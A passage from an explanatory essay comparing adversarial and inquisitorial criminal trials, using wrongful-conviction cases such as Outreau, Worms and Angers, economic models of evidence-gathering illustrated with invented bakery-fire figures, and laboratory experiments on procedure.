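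Fegert and colleagues accept that the judgment improved the quality of these reports, but they think courts now misuse it. Despite the statistical term, the expert is interpreting a text, and the method has no known error rate. An expert who cannot exclude suggestion has shown only that the statement might be untrue. But courts tend to treat the result as a yes-or-no answer, and suggestion often cannot be excluded once a child has attended therapy. This most harms witnesses with disabilities or severe trauma. Recordings of the abuse made convictions possible in some recent German cases that would otherwise have been one person's word against another's. Fegert and colleagues still want to keep the underlying method because they know of no better one.

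### Angers

A comparison limited to false accusations would favour whichever procedure acquits most often. The Angers case, in western France, went through the same procedure as Outreau in the same years, and its convictions largely stood. It concerned the abuse of 45 children, aged from a few months to twelve years, between 1999 and 2002. Some parents had prostituted their children.

The inquiry had several separate starting points. In November 2000, a 16-year-old girl accused a man of rapes in the early 1990s. He was already in prison for another offence. The police investigated his brother, who also had a conviction for sexual offences, and through him came to suspect a couple with four children. In February 2002, a woman accused her former partner of abusing her five-year-old daughter. An earlier conviction doesn't prove a later crime, but it could not have resulted from the way children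 were questioned in 2002. In July 2005, the assize court convicted 62 people and acquitted three.

Not all 62 were necessarily guilty. The judges and jurors also had a recent warning that the first Outreau court lacked, because the Angers trial opened in March 2005, ten months after Outreau's main accuser had admitted in open court that she had lied.

### Comparing the results

| Case and country | Procedure | Accused | Convicted at first | Later cleared | Cause of collapse |
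|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMartin, United States | Adversarial | 7 | 0 | No convictions to clear | Tapes of suggestive interviews |
| Kern County, United States | Adversarial | 46 arrested, on one count | At least 38, including 8 plea bargains without prison | 20 | Withdrawn accusations, misconduct and legal errors |
| Outreau, France | Inquisitorial, with an investigating judge | 17 tried | 10 | 6 | Main accuser's retraction and a full second trial |
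| Worms, Germany | Inquisitorial, with prosecutors investigating | 25 | 0 | No convictions to clear | Psychologists' finding of suggestion |
| Angers, France | Inquisitorial, with an investigating judge | 65 | 62 | Convictions largely stood | Did not collapse |

Results differ as much within each procedure as between the two. Adversarial trials in California ended in acquittals and deadlock at McMartin but in sentences of several centuries in Kern County. In inquisitorial systems, the Mainz court acquitted everybody in the Worms trials, while the first Outreau court convicted six innocent people. Counting defendants makes the comparison look more precise than it is, because the cases against people accused together mostly depended on the same statements. The Worms trials, with 25 defendants, are therefore closer to one test of German procedure than to 25 separate tests.

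The way adults interviewed the children probably mattered more than the form of trial. At McMartin, in Kern County and at Worms, people who already believed in the abuse asked children suggestive questions, and the courts received the answers as evidence. Neither a defence lawyer nor an investigating judge can recover what a child would have said to a neutral interviewer. They can only find out how the questioning went, if they have a recording or a full account of it. Better interviews would not have been enough at Outreau, where adults who confessed to abuse also accused innocent people.

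These cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. False accusations rarely become well known if a prosecutor quietly drops them, or if they send an innocent person to prison and are never exposed. Without the Innocence Project, Stoll might still count as rightly convicted. The Worms court also sat about ten years after the Kern County juries. By then psychologists had studied the American cases and learned much more about how suggestion affects children, so a German court in 1985 might have convicted.

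Procedure seems to have made more difference after a conviction. The six innocent people who appealed at Outreau had a complete second trial, including witness testimony, and were cleared within 17 months of the first verdict. Stoll's accusers began to withdraw their statements soon after his trial, but the courts released his co-defendants because an expert had been excluded and left him in prison for another 14 years. A full rehearing would have let him present the boys' retractions to a court much earlier. However, this advantage comes from French appeals, not from inquisitorial procedure in general. If the Mainz court had convicted the Worms defendants, they could have appealed only on points of law.

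## In theory, when does a contest find facts better than a neutral investigator?

The best-known argument for the contest comes from Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher. A joint conference of the American bar association and law schools adopted it in 1958, and *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (Freedman, 1998) quotes it at length. Fuller observed that a judge hearing evidence soon notices a familiar pattern and labels the case to match. Even a diligent, unprejudiced judge can do this, because nobody can tell which testimony is relevant without a tentative theory, so an investigator has to form one early. The investigator then holds on to that theory and pays less attention to evidence against it. Fuller thought only opposing presentations could counter the tendency to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar", because a judge who has to hear both sides puts off choosing between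 them.

Monroe Freedman, a law professor who defended the adversarial system, also argued that a lawyer whose client is losing has a strong reason to keep looking, while a neutral investigator who feels sure of the answer has little. Supporters of inquisitorial procedure reply that a judge can pursue every line of inquiry, including those that neither party wants to open. Freedman answered that the judge is also free to pursue only the first promising one. He cited Boštjan Zupančič, who worked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana. Zupančič thought that a magistrate who opens a file containing only a police report and a prosecutor's request starts with a hypothesis of guilt and tries to verify it.

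The American judge Marvin Frankel thought the contest sacrificed too much truth. Lawyers try to win, he argued, and winning often means keeping back harmful facts or making an honest witness look unreliable. A passive judge knows too little about the case to correct this. The legal historian John Langbein objected in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985) that American lawyers rehearse their witnesses and look for experts who will support them. In German civil cases, the judge questions the witnesses and chooses the experts, while the lawyers still argue for their clients. Langbein wanted American lawyers to keep arguing for their clients but leave the gathering of facts to judges.

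Both sides can be right, because Fuller worried about how judges interpret evidence, while Langbein worried about what happens to it before it reaches them. The Dutch judges who decided to convict and then skipped inquiries that could have exonerated a defendant fit Fuller's account, while Frankel's and Langbein's better describes the McMartin prosecutors, who withheld evidence. Economists have built models to work out when each problem is worse.

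### Drawing conclusions from silence

Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, a working paper published in a journal in 1998, compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two self-interested parties. He found the contest strictly better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. A court that knows each party shows only what helps it can learn something when a party has nothing to show.

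Suppose, for example, that half of all suspicious bakery fires are arson and half are accidents. When a fire is arson, the prosecution finds proof of it 80% of the time. When it is an accident, the defence, with far less money, finds proof only 20% of the time. Each side presents any proof it has, and neither can forge any. If neither side presents proof, the fire was probably an accident, because this happens in 80% of accidents but only 20% of arsons. The court should therefore rule it an accident. The court is then wrong only when the prosecution fails to prove an arson, which happens in 10% of all cases.

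Now suppose an investigator finds proof half the time, whether the fire was arson or an accident. That is the average of the two parties' success rates. When the investigator finds nothing, arson and accident remain equally likely, so the court has to guess, and it is wrong in 25% of all cases.

Shin attributes the contest's advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. In the bakery example, raising the prosecution's success rate to 90% and lowering the defence's to 10% leaves the average at 50% but cuts the court's error rate from 10% to 5%. The better the prosecution is at finding proof, the more its failure to find any counts in the defendant's favour. If both parties succeed half the time, the contest and the investigator do equally well in this simplified version. An investigator who finds proof of arson more easily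 than proof of an accident could also learn from a failed search, so the contest's advantage in the example depends on the investigator being equally good at finding both.

This reasoning supports the ordinary rule that the prosecution carries the burden of proof. It also shows that the jury in Kern County's Pitts case should have treated the failure to find films or photographs of the alleged abuse as evidence for the defence, because the police were well placed to find such material if it existed.

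However, a court can use silence in this way only if it has a fair idea of what each side could have found, and if the evidence is of a kind that a party can hide but cannot invent. A fire report is close to this kind of evidence, but a child's statement after months of suggestive questioning is not, because the questioning may have produced it.

### Paying people to search

Shin's comparison takes the parties' information as given. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how an authority can get people to look for information when it cannot see how hard they try. They assumed that the authority can reward a searcher only according to the decision that follows. In that case, two advocates can be much cheaper than one neutral searcher.

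In another example with invented figures, one search may find evidence of arson and another evidence of an accident. Each takes one unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If only one search succeeds, the authority reaches a clear decision. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the case stays open, as it does if both fail. The authority pays only for clear decisions, because rewarding an open case would also reward a searcher who did nothing.

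A neutral searcher who has made one search has little reason to make a second. The second search produces a clear decision when the first fails and the second succeeds (0.6 × 0.4 = 24%), but spoils one when both succeed (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%), so it raises the chance of a reward by only eight percentage points. The reward must therefore be 12.5 units to justify one unit of effort. The searcher earns it 48% of the time, so the authority pays six units on average.

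Each of the two advocates earns a reward only if the decision goes their way. An advocate who searches has a 24% chance of winning and one who does nothing has none, so a reward of about 4.2 units is enough to persuade each to search. On average the authority pays each advocate one unit, and the total of two units is a third of what it would pay a neutral searcher. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no reward of this kind would persuade the neutral searcher to make both, because the second search would be at least as likely to spoil a clear result as to create one.

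*Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of this work, finds that partisan agents are cheaper than impartial ones even when the authority can pay for the evidence itself.

Investigating judges are paid a salary whether or not they reach a clear decision, and many presumably care about getting the answer right. The model therefore applies to them only to the extent that their careers or self-respect depend on reaching one. A judge who has kept a suspect in jail for a year may well see evidence of innocence as a threat to the result, and so have a motive to leave the oven unexamined, in addition to the confirmation bias that Rassin measured. But advocates may also fail to report what they find by accident. A prosecutor who earns a reputation by winning has a reason to hide a report on the oven, so a contest needs enforceable disclosure rules.

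### Extreme evidence and average evidence

Even if both procedures generate the same evidence, they may use it differently. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) treats each procedure as a way of estimating an unknown quantity. In the contest, each party presents its most favourable piece of evidence, and the court bases its estimate on those two extremes. The idealised investigator averages a whole sample. The parties have better information, while the investigator is neutral, and Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither procedure is always better.

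Suppose the court needs to know when the bakery fire began. The prosecution wants an early time, because Paul reached his undeclared job later that evening, and the defence wants a late one. Ten witnesses each give a time. Their errors are independent and uniformly distributed, meaning each witness is equally likely to give any time up to half an hour before or after the true one. In the contest, the prosecution calls the witness with the earliest time, the defence calls the one with the latest, and the court takes the midpoint. The investigator averages all ten times. This example is invented and simpler than Kobayashi and Froeb's model.

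When an estimate has no bias, its variance is its average squared distance from the truth. For *n* draws from a uniform distribution of width 1, the variance is 1/[2(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)] for the midpoint of the two extremes and 1/(12*n*) for the mean. With ten witnesses, that gives 0.0038 for the contest and 0.0083 for the investigator. The partisan method is more accurate here because no witness can be more than half an hour wrong, so the two extremes confine the truth to a narrow range. Once the court knows the extremes, the other eight witnesses add no information, and averaging them in makes the estimate worse.

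If the investigator also favours one side by 0.1 hours (six minutes), the squared bias of 0.01 raises the mean's squared error to 0.0183. This bias makes the investigator less accurate, but in this case the contest was more accurate even before the bias was added.

The ranking depends heavily on how witnesses' errors are distributed. Across the table, the variance of a single witness's error stays the same and only the shape of the distribution changes. The figures in minutes are the square roots of the average squared errors.

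| Distribution of witnesses' errors | Contest: midpoint of extremes | Unbiased investigator: mean | Investigator with six-minute bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0038 (3.7 minutes) | 0.0083 (5.5 minutes) | 0.0183 (8.1 minutes) |
| Normal (bell-shaped) | 0.0155 (7.5 minutes) | 0.0083 (5.5 minutes) | 0.0183 (8.1 minutes) |
| Double exponential (heavier tails) | 0.0343 (11.1 minutes) | 0.0083 (5.5 minutes) | 0.0183 (8.1 minutes) |

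With a normal distribution, the contest beats the biased investigator but loses to the unbiased one. With a double exponential distribution, most witnesses are nearly right and a few are badly wrong. The contest then loses to both investigators, because the parties call those few witnesses to testify. The investigator would need a bias of almost ten minutes to do as badly as the contest.

Accusations that grow under questioning probably resemble the last row more than the first, because nothing limits how far a witness can stray from the truth. Children in the McMartin case, for example, described flying witches. In practice, the other side can attack a wild claim, and a jury may reject it outright. The midpoint rule allows for neither, so it understates how well a contest with good cross-examination would work.

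### Choosing between two stories

Courts often have to accept either one party's account or the other's. In *Adversarial Decision-Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) modelled this choice, assuming that everyone already has the same evidence. Each party proposes an explanation of the evidence, and the court picks the one that seems more likely to have produced it. A party that exaggerates gains more if it wins, but is less likely to win.

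If a court can perfectly rank explanations by how well the evidence supports them, both parties will offer the best-supported one. If either exaggerates even slightly, the other can win with an explanation closer to the evidence. Competition therefore leads the court to the answer a perfect neutral expert would have given.

When a court sometimes misjudges which explanation is better, both parties exaggerate. In one of the paper's examples, rescaled here to run from 0 to 100, two pieces of evidence point to damages of 20 and 50, and the best-supported figure is 34.9. The plaintiff argues for 50.7 and wins 43% of the time, while the defendant argues for 25.3. The average award is 36.2, which slightly favours the plaintiff, who has the weaker evidence and makes the more extreme claim.

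The average is close to the best-supported figure, but no defendant pays the average. The court awards either 50.7 or 25.3, both far from 34.9. Criminal courts usually either convict or acquit, so a procedure whose errors cancel out over many cases is little comfort to a defendant.

Froeb and colleagues also found that the party with weaker evidence does best by claiming that the evidence is uninformative. The McMartin defence used the tapes to argue that the children's statements proved little, and it was justified in doing so. A court therefore cannot assume that a party is hiding the truth just because it says the evidence proves little.

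The bias shrinks as the court gets better at comparing explanations or receives more evidence. However, the proof that more evidence helps assumes that each piece is drawn independently, so a hundred interviews by the same suggestive interviewer would not reduce the bias in this way.

### The cost of exaggeration

The rehearsed witnesses and hired experts Langbein complains about can distort evidence, but distorting it takes money and effort. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) includes this cost in a model of a dispute over damages, in which both parties know the true amount and the judge knows only what such claims are usually worth. Giving evidence has a fixed cost, and the cost of distorting it rises with the square of the distortion. The parties decide whether to testify in the contest, while in the inquisitorial version the judge decides in advance whether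 to hear nobody, one party or both.

Suppose claims of this kind average 100 and giving evidence costs 10. In the contest, the plaintiff testifies only if the true amount is at least 110, and the defendant only if it is at most 90. Between those figures, neither party would gain enough to cover the cost, so both stay silent and the judge awards 100, which is wrong by less than 10. The parties spend money only when the case is unusual enough for their evidence to matter, whereas the inquisitorial judge has to decide whether to gather evidence without knowing how unusual the case is.

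If distortion is not too costly overall, the inquisitorial judge does better when accuracy matters very little or a great deal, because the judge can refuse all testimony in a trivial case and insist on it in a grave one. The contest does better in between. A serious criminal charge is a grave case, which favours the inquisitorial judge, although the model concerns sums of money and not guilt.

When the parties can exaggerate, whether they testify together matters more than the order in which they testify. Suppose distorting a claim by *d* costs 0.01*d*². If the judge orders the plaintiff to testify alone, the plaintiff exaggerates by 50, at a cost of 25. If the judge orders both parties to testify, each exaggerates by only 25, and the total cost is 12.5. The cost falls because the judge gives each party's claim only half the weight, so each gains less by exaggerating. When distortion is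 a large part of the cost and the judge starts out very uncertain, this saving makes the inquisitorial procedure better however much accuracy matters.

In the model, parties exaggerate less when the judge hears opponents together. An investigating judge may also hold a grouped confrontation, in which several accusers face a suspect and hear one another's answers. Because the accusers are on the same side, the model gives no reason to expect them to exaggerate less. They can also use what they hear to make their accounts match.

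In this model, lying wastes money but never deceives the judge. The judge knows exactly how much exaggeration is in a party's interest, subtracts that amount and arrives at the truth. Narrative error happens when a court cannot make such a correction, perhaps because the witness sincerely believes the false account. Emons and Fluet therefore explain when hearing more testimony is worth its cost, but not how a court detects a false story. They also describe their two procedures as extremes, and suggest that an active judge could do better than either by choosing when to summon the parties and when to let them decide whether to appear.

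### Unequal resources

The midpoint in the bakery example worked well partly because both sides had access to the same ten witnesses. If the prosecution can find ten witnesses but the defence can afford to look for only two others, the prosecution's earliest witness will probably be close to the early extreme, while the defence's later witness may be far from the late one. Even with uniform errors, the midpoint is then about seven minutes too early on average, and the typical error rises from 3.7 minutes to 10.4. A judge who knew about the imbalance and corrected for this bias would still have a typical error of 7.5 minutes, compared with 5.5 for an unbiased investigator who averaged ten witnesses.

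Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, reached a similar conclusion about spending. They found that the contest always costs society less for any given quality of justice. But the parties' wealth largely determines how much investigation takes place, so the quality may be poor and very unequal. Inquisitorial procedure can do better because the state controls the whole investigative budget. This supports public funding of the defence as much as it supports an investigating judge. The inquisitorial advantage also depends on the state spending the budget well, and a judge who spends it all pursuing one theory leaves the defendant no better off.

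Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler (2025), in *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems*, found that the better system depends on how unequal the parties are. Both parties give the court biased information, but the judge in a judge-led system has more power to limit the bias. Between equal parties, the contest leads to better settlements, presumably because their biases largely offset each other. Once one party has more than a fairly moderate advantage in costs or resources, the judge-led system does better because the judge can restrain the stronger party.

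Their result concerns settlements, but most criminal defendants face an opponent with far greater resources. The models that favour the contest therefore fit the Wenatchee defendants who could pay for private lawyers better than they fit the poorer ones who pleaded guilty.

### Evidence that the questioner has shaped

The bakery calculations so far assume that the witnesses' errors are independent. Suppose instead that an officer lets slip a time for the fire before the interviews, which shifts all ten witnesses' answers 0.3 of an hour (18 minutes) earlier. The answers are as widely spread as before, so nothing in the numbers looks odd. With uniform errors, the squared error of the midpoint rises from 0.0038 to 0.0938 and that of the mean from 0.0083 to 0.0983, giving typical errors of 18.4 and 18.8 minutes. The choice between a contest and an investigator now makes almost no difference,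 and interviewing another hundred witnesses in the same way would only make the court more confident in the wrong time.

If the officer influences only one witness, the investigator's average is distorted less than the midpoint. Suppose that witness's time is an hour too early and the other nine are unaffected. The mean moves by six minutes, but the midpoint moves by 18 minutes on average, because the prosecution can now present an unusually early time. The defence could limit the damage by proving what the officer said, but only if someone recorded the conversation or the witness remembers it.

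A party is more likely than a neutral investigator to look for such proof, particularly if the investigator asked the leading question. These models don't capture this advantage of the contest, because none of them includes a questioner who changes what honest witnesses believe. The advantage depends on the proof reaching the jury, which happened with the McMartin tapes but not with the psychologist's testimony in Stoll's case.

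Evidence from someone the officer never spoke to would help more than a better way of combining the ten answers. If errors are uniformly distributed, one such witness has a typical error of 17.3 minutes, slightly smaller than that of all ten influenced witnesses together. But if the court just averages that witness's answer with the other ten, the expected bias falls only from 18 minutes to a little over 16.

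## What have laboratory comparisons of the two procedures found?

The economists who modelled the two procedures had to make many assumptions about people, such as that a losing lawyer keeps looking for evidence and that a judge draws the right conclusion when a party has nothing to show. In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, both of the University of North Carolina, began testing such assumptions in the laboratory. They concluded that adversarial procedure was superior. Critics replied that the experiments represented inquisitorial procedure badly, and another group of researchers later ran experiments in which each dispute had a correct outcome.

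### Offsetting an expectation of guilt

Fuller had argued that two opposing presentations stop a judge from settling too soon on a familiar pattern. Thibaut, Walker and a graduate student, E. Allan Lind, tested this in 1972. College students acted as judges in a case about a tavern fight, in which the defendant had responded to an assault with force. They had to decide whether he had used more force than the law of self-defence allows. Beforehand, the experimenters read half the students a series of other cases in which such force had mostly been unlawful, so these students came to the case expecting guilt.

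All the students then heard the same fifty short statements. Half suggested that the defendant had acted lawfully, and half that he had not. In the adversarial version, two people sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out the statements for one side. In the inquisitorial version, one person read out all fifty, sorted into the same two groups.

Among students with no prior expectation, the number of presenters did not significantly affect the verdicts. Among those who expected guilt, significantly more found the defendant guilty after hearing a single presenter. This difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the statements against him. The side presented last also had more influence on the verdict, which supports the idea that German defendants benefit from having the last word.

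Diamond and Zeisel, a psychologist and a legal sociologist who reviewed Thibaut and Walker's book in 1977, suggested as an explanation that people expect an advocate to be biased and discount what he tells them, but are less critical of someone who appears neutral. If they are right, a French case file may persuade readers more than a prosecutor's brief with the same contents, because the official who compiled the file had a duty to seek the truth.

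In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), the comparative law scholar Damaska argued that the experiment's inquisitorial version left out most of what defines inquisitorial procedure. An inquisitorial judge questions the witnesses, but the student judges only listened in both versions. They also heard no witnesses, only statements of fact that they had no reason to doubt. Damaska thought this was closer to a trial's closing speeches than to the presentation of evidence, and continental courts also hear closing speeches from opposing sides.

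The case also had no correct verdict, because the experimenters had balanced the statements evenly. The students who followed their expectation of guilt may have been right about the law of self-defence and those who resisted it wrong. A procedure that makes judges more reluctant to convict will produce fewer false convictions, but not necessarily more correct verdicts.

Damaska accepted the narrower conclusion that, in close cases, two opposing summaries offset an expectation of guilt better than a single summary does. That could matter in abuse cases that depend on one person's word against another's. But the experiment did not test how well either procedure exposes a false story, because the students never had to find out whether any of the fifty statements was false.

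### Searching for facts

Supporters of party-led trials also claim that partisan lawyers find more evidence. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a similar tavern case. The experimenters told half of them to advance one party's interests and said that their pay would depend partly on the verdict. They told the others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and said that the verdict would not affect their pay. They also told each student which kind of lawyer was supposedly on the other side.

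The students had five opportunities to buy facts about the case. Each fact cost more points than the last, and the students believed that spending points would reduce their pay, much as an investigation takes a lawyer time and effort. The experimenters set the share of facts favouring a student's side at a quarter, half or three-quarters.

When at least half the facts were favourable, partisan lawyers did not buy significantly more facts than lawyers working for the court. When only a quarter were favourable, partisan lawyers bought about 26 facts on average and the court's lawyers about 20. This supports Freedman's argument that a lawyer whose client is losing has a strong reason to keep looking, but not the broader claim that a contest brings out more evidence. The judge received about the same number of different facts, between 18 and 20, from every combination of lawyers.

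The mix of facts did change, because partisan lawyers held back nearly everything that harmed their client, while lawyers working for the court passed on almost exactly the mix they had found. Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would have received from both lawyers together. The table shows the percentage of facts that favour one party. In the last row, the partisan lawyer represents that party.

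| Pair of lawyers | Share presented when 50% of the facts found were favourable | Share presented when 25% were favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Both work for the court | About 50% | About 25% |
| Both are partisan | About 50% | About 36% |
| One is partisan, the other works for the court | About 60% | About 33% |

Two partisan lawyers changed the balance of evidence only when it was uneven, and always in favour of the weaker side. Lind and colleagues saw this as protection against sampling error, which occurs when the facts someone happens to find do not represent all the evidence. Lawyers who work for the court pass on an unrepresentative sample, such as the one-sided file in the bakery case, without correcting it.

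This protection can also introduce error. Suppose a quarter of the facts found favour the defendant, and the true share is either a half or a quarter. If it is a half, two partisan lawyers reduce the error to 14 percentage points, from 25 with lawyers working for the court. If it is a quarter, partisan lawyers produce an error of 11 points, while lawyers working for the court would make none. With these figures, using partisan lawyers gives a smaller average error only if the uneven sample is more likely than not to be misleading. That is quite possible after an investigator has pursued one suspect for months, but less likely after a balanced inquiry.

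The students also had an easier task than most defence lawyers, since there were always more facts to buy and they had only one case to win. Diamond and Zeisel pointed out that an overworked public defender with many cases may respond to bad news about one by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time on a client with better prospects. The guilty pleas in Wenatchee suggest that this objection is serious.

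The label "inquisitorial" can also mislead. Lind and colleagues likened their inquisitorial pairs to Soviet criminal courts, where both lawyers seemed mainly to assist the judge. They likened the mixed pairs to German courts, where the defence lawyer is partisan and the prosecutor less so. French procedure is also closer to the mixed pairs. In those pairs, the evidence favoured the partisan lawyer's client by about ten points more than it should have, whatever the lawyers had found. This suggests that continental procedure would give defendants a steady advantage, but the result may not apply to France, because the partisan students could buy facts for themselves and French defence lawyers depend on the investigating judge.

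The facts were prepared in advance, so a student's questions could not change what a witness remembered. The experiment therefore measured how lawyers search for and select evidence, but not how they might distort it.

### Lawyers' influence on witnesses and on themselves

Damaska thought that preparing witnesses did more harm than selecting facts. A lawyer who interviews a witness before the trial usually hopes for a particular answer. The witness may sense this and unconsciously fill gaps in memory with details that suit the lawyer's case. By the trial, the witness may mistake those details for memories. Continental courts reduce this risk by treating all witnesses as the court's own, and a lawyer there who coaches a witness may come close to committing a crime.

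However, Damaska acknowledged that all questioning distorts memory to some degree, and that a judge who has read the file also asks questions with a theory in mind. In the McMartin and Worms cases, people outside the courts had asked children leading questions long before a trial lawyer could have coached them, so a ban on coaching by lawyers would not have prevented this.

Lawyers may come to believe their own side's case as well. In Lind and colleagues' experiment, partisan lawyers passed on slightly more facts that harmed their client when the opponent was also partisan. The experimenters suspected that competition had made these lawyers so eager to win that they mistook some harmful facts for helpful ones. Students who overestimated the share of favourable facts did tend to pass on a lower proportion of the favourable facts they had (a correlation of −0.60). Diamond and Zeisel suggested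 instead that the students may have disclosed damaging facts before the other side could, as defence lawyers do when they mention a client's criminal record first.

The review article *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) concludes that taking a partisan role skews how people in the legal system interpret evidence and what they believe about a case, which supports the idea that lawyers can mislead themselves. A judge who expects lawyers to exaggerate deliberately can allow for it, but will find it harder to correct for an error the lawyer sincerely believes.

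In a 2008 experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins, competition between two expert witnesses led both to tell the truth and improved the decisions of the people who heard them. This is encouraging for disputes between experts, such as the one over the first psychologist's report in the Ansbach case. It is less encouraging when the witness is a child who has come to believe a false account, because no incentive can make the child report a truth he or she no longer remembers.

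### Bringing out a hidden fact

Block, Parker and colleagues (2010), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, answered two of Damaska's objections. They gave the inquisitorial judge an active role, and they knew which party ought to win. In their game, two people dispute a sum of money and a third, the referee, decides the dispute. One party, "Mr. Wrong", ought to lose and knows a fact that would discredit him. The other is called "Mr. Right".

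In the adversarial version, the two parties decide which facts to bring out and how to present them, and the referee stays passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controls both the inquiry and the decision, and the parties are only witnesses with an interest in the result. The experimenters also varied whether Mr. Right had a clue to the damaging fact that Mr. Wrong was hiding. He had none under "private" information and had one under "correlated" information. The experimenters measured how often the fact came out and how accurate the decisions were.

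Inquisitorial procedure did better on both measures when information was private, and adversarial procedure did better on both when information was correlated. A version of the bakery case shows what may explain the result for private information. Suppose the owner sues Paul for the cost of the fire, although an electrician had warned the owner that the oven was dangerous. If Paul doesn't know about the warning, his lawyer is unlikely to ask about it, and the owner will not mention it. A judge who controls the inquiry can ask the owner general questions about the building and follow up on a hesitant answer.

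Now suppose Paul once saw the electrician arguing with the owner beside the oven. His lawyer knows what to ask and has a strong reason to press for an answer. The judge has the same powers as before but won't know to ask about the argument unless Paul gets a chance to mention it and the judge realises that it matters.

The parties to a criminal case can have either kind of information. While prosecutors were withholding evidence of the first complainant's mental illness, the McMartin defence could not easily ask about it. An official with access to everything might have brought it out sooner. The defence did have the interview tapes, which showed its lawyers which parts of the children's accounts to challenge. An innocent person accused by a stranger often has neither kind of help, because he knows the accusation is false but not why the accuser made it.

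That would seem to favour an investigating judge, but the experiment's referees had not spent months building a case against one of the parties or asked for anyone's detention, as such a judge may have. Someone in the room also knew the fact that would decide the game. In an abuse case where every witness believes a false story, even the best questioner cannot get them to admit the truth, because they don't know it.

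### Deciding when the fact stays hidden

Neither procedure always revealed the fact. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) examined how people decided the disputes in which it stayed hidden. These disputes tested Shin's model, in which a court learns something from a well-informed party's failure to produce proof. The people deciding them did not reason as the model requires. In the published version, *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, Block and Parker (2004) also reported that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate than adversarial ones when the fact stayed hidden.

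A court that fails to draw that inference can make more errors. In the example of the suspicious bakery fires, the court erred 10% of the time when it took the prosecution's silence as a sign of an accident. If it had guessed whenever neither side had proof, it would have erred 25% of the time, the same as with the neutral investigator. The contest's whole advantage therefore came from drawing the right conclusion from silence.

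In a criminal trial, the burden of proof can make some of this reasoning unnecessary. Jurors who acquit whenever the prosecution fails to prove its case do not need to work out what the failure implies. But they do need to notice the failure, and the jury in Kern County's Pitts case convicted despite the missing photographs.

Block and Parker also found that deciders in the adversarial procedure were more likely to divide the money equally. If one party deserves all of a $100 prize, an equal split is always off by $50. A referee who picks a winner and is right 60% of the time is off by only $40 on average, but gives the whole prize to the wrong person 40% of the time. Splitting therefore avoids the worst errors but is never right in such cases, and it is not an option for a criminal court.

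In a more recent Swiss experiment, 234 participants played doctors and patients in malpractice disputes. Under the inquisitorial rules, they spent less on litigation but settled less often (43.5% of disputes against 51%). Doctors also took more care to avoid harming patients, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Careful doctors won more often, but the experiment did not measure accuracy, because it assumed that a more active judge would help the party who deserved to win. Nobody played the judge. The experimenters represented the judge's work as a head start for whichever party was in the right, and made it larger in the inquisitorial version (70 points against 20).

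### Liking a procedure and trusting its results

Thibaut and Walker also relied on evidence about which procedure people prefer. Hans Crombag, one of the psychologists who developed the theory of anchored narratives, wrote in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003) that Thibaut and Walker considered adversarial procedure better at establishing facts and combating bias. By his account, they also claimed that participants invariably preferred it, whichever procedure they were used to at home. This preference was the most consistent of these results, but it is not evidence that the procedure finds the truth.

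In one of the preference experiments that Diamond and Zeisel describe, participants were accused of business espionage. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing about their guilt. They then tried each participant under one of the two procedures and announced a verdict. Both participants and observers favoured adversarial trials. In another experiment, students from the United States, England, France and Germany chose between four ways of presenting evidence, and each national group preferred the adversarial one. Diamond and Zeisel found this impressive but wondered whether less educated adults would agree, since college students may be more reluctant to hand control to an official.

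Part of the appeal seems to be having a lawyer of one's own. Thibaut and Walker's book separates three features of adversarial procedure: there are two lawyers instead of one, each lawyer takes a client's side, and the client chooses the lawyer. Each feature increased participants' satisfaction by the same amount, while only the number of lawyers affected observers' satisfaction. Latour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction*, studied the reasons for this preference with 124 observers and 99 male students who believed they were innocent. Innocent and guilty defendants both have good reason to want someone on their side, so a defendant's satisfaction doesn't help a court determine whether he is guilty.

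Another result in the book, more useful for designing a trial, is that making the judge in an adversarial trial very active or very passive did not change how just participants thought the trial was. A judge who asks more questions might therefore make such a trial more accurate without making it seem less fair. This fits Schünemann and Bandilla's preference for an active judge who knows nothing about the case beforehand, although nobody has shown that real defendants would react as the participants did.

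Sevier's *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (2014) gives another reason not to judge a trial's accuracy by people's opinions of it. In the second study, litigants' views of how much truth and justice an adversarial trial had produced depended heavily on its outcome, while the outcome did not affect their views under inquisitorial procedure. Presumably, people who win a contest are more likely to think it reached the truth. Steadier opinions under inquisitorial procedure may make it easier for losers to accept a verdict, but people can also consistently trust a procedure that leads to wrong verdicts.

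### A trial with a false witness

None of these experiments asked a judge to detect a coherent story built on false testimony. In 1975, Damaska had outlined an experiment that could. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and list every fact a careful viewer could observe. They would show the film to witnesses and could add a false witness to see how far the lie distorted the result. Some judges would first watch other clips that gave them a mistaken idea of what usually happens in such cases.

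In the inquisitorial trials, each witness would give a free account, and the judge would then question them. The judge might have a short file, and could bring witnesses who contradicted each other face to face. In the adversarial trials, lawyers would prepare their own witnesses, question them and cross-examine the other side's before a passive judge. Every judge would then write down their factual findings. Unlike the students' verdicts in the tavern case, the researchers could mark these findings right or wrong by comparing them with the film.

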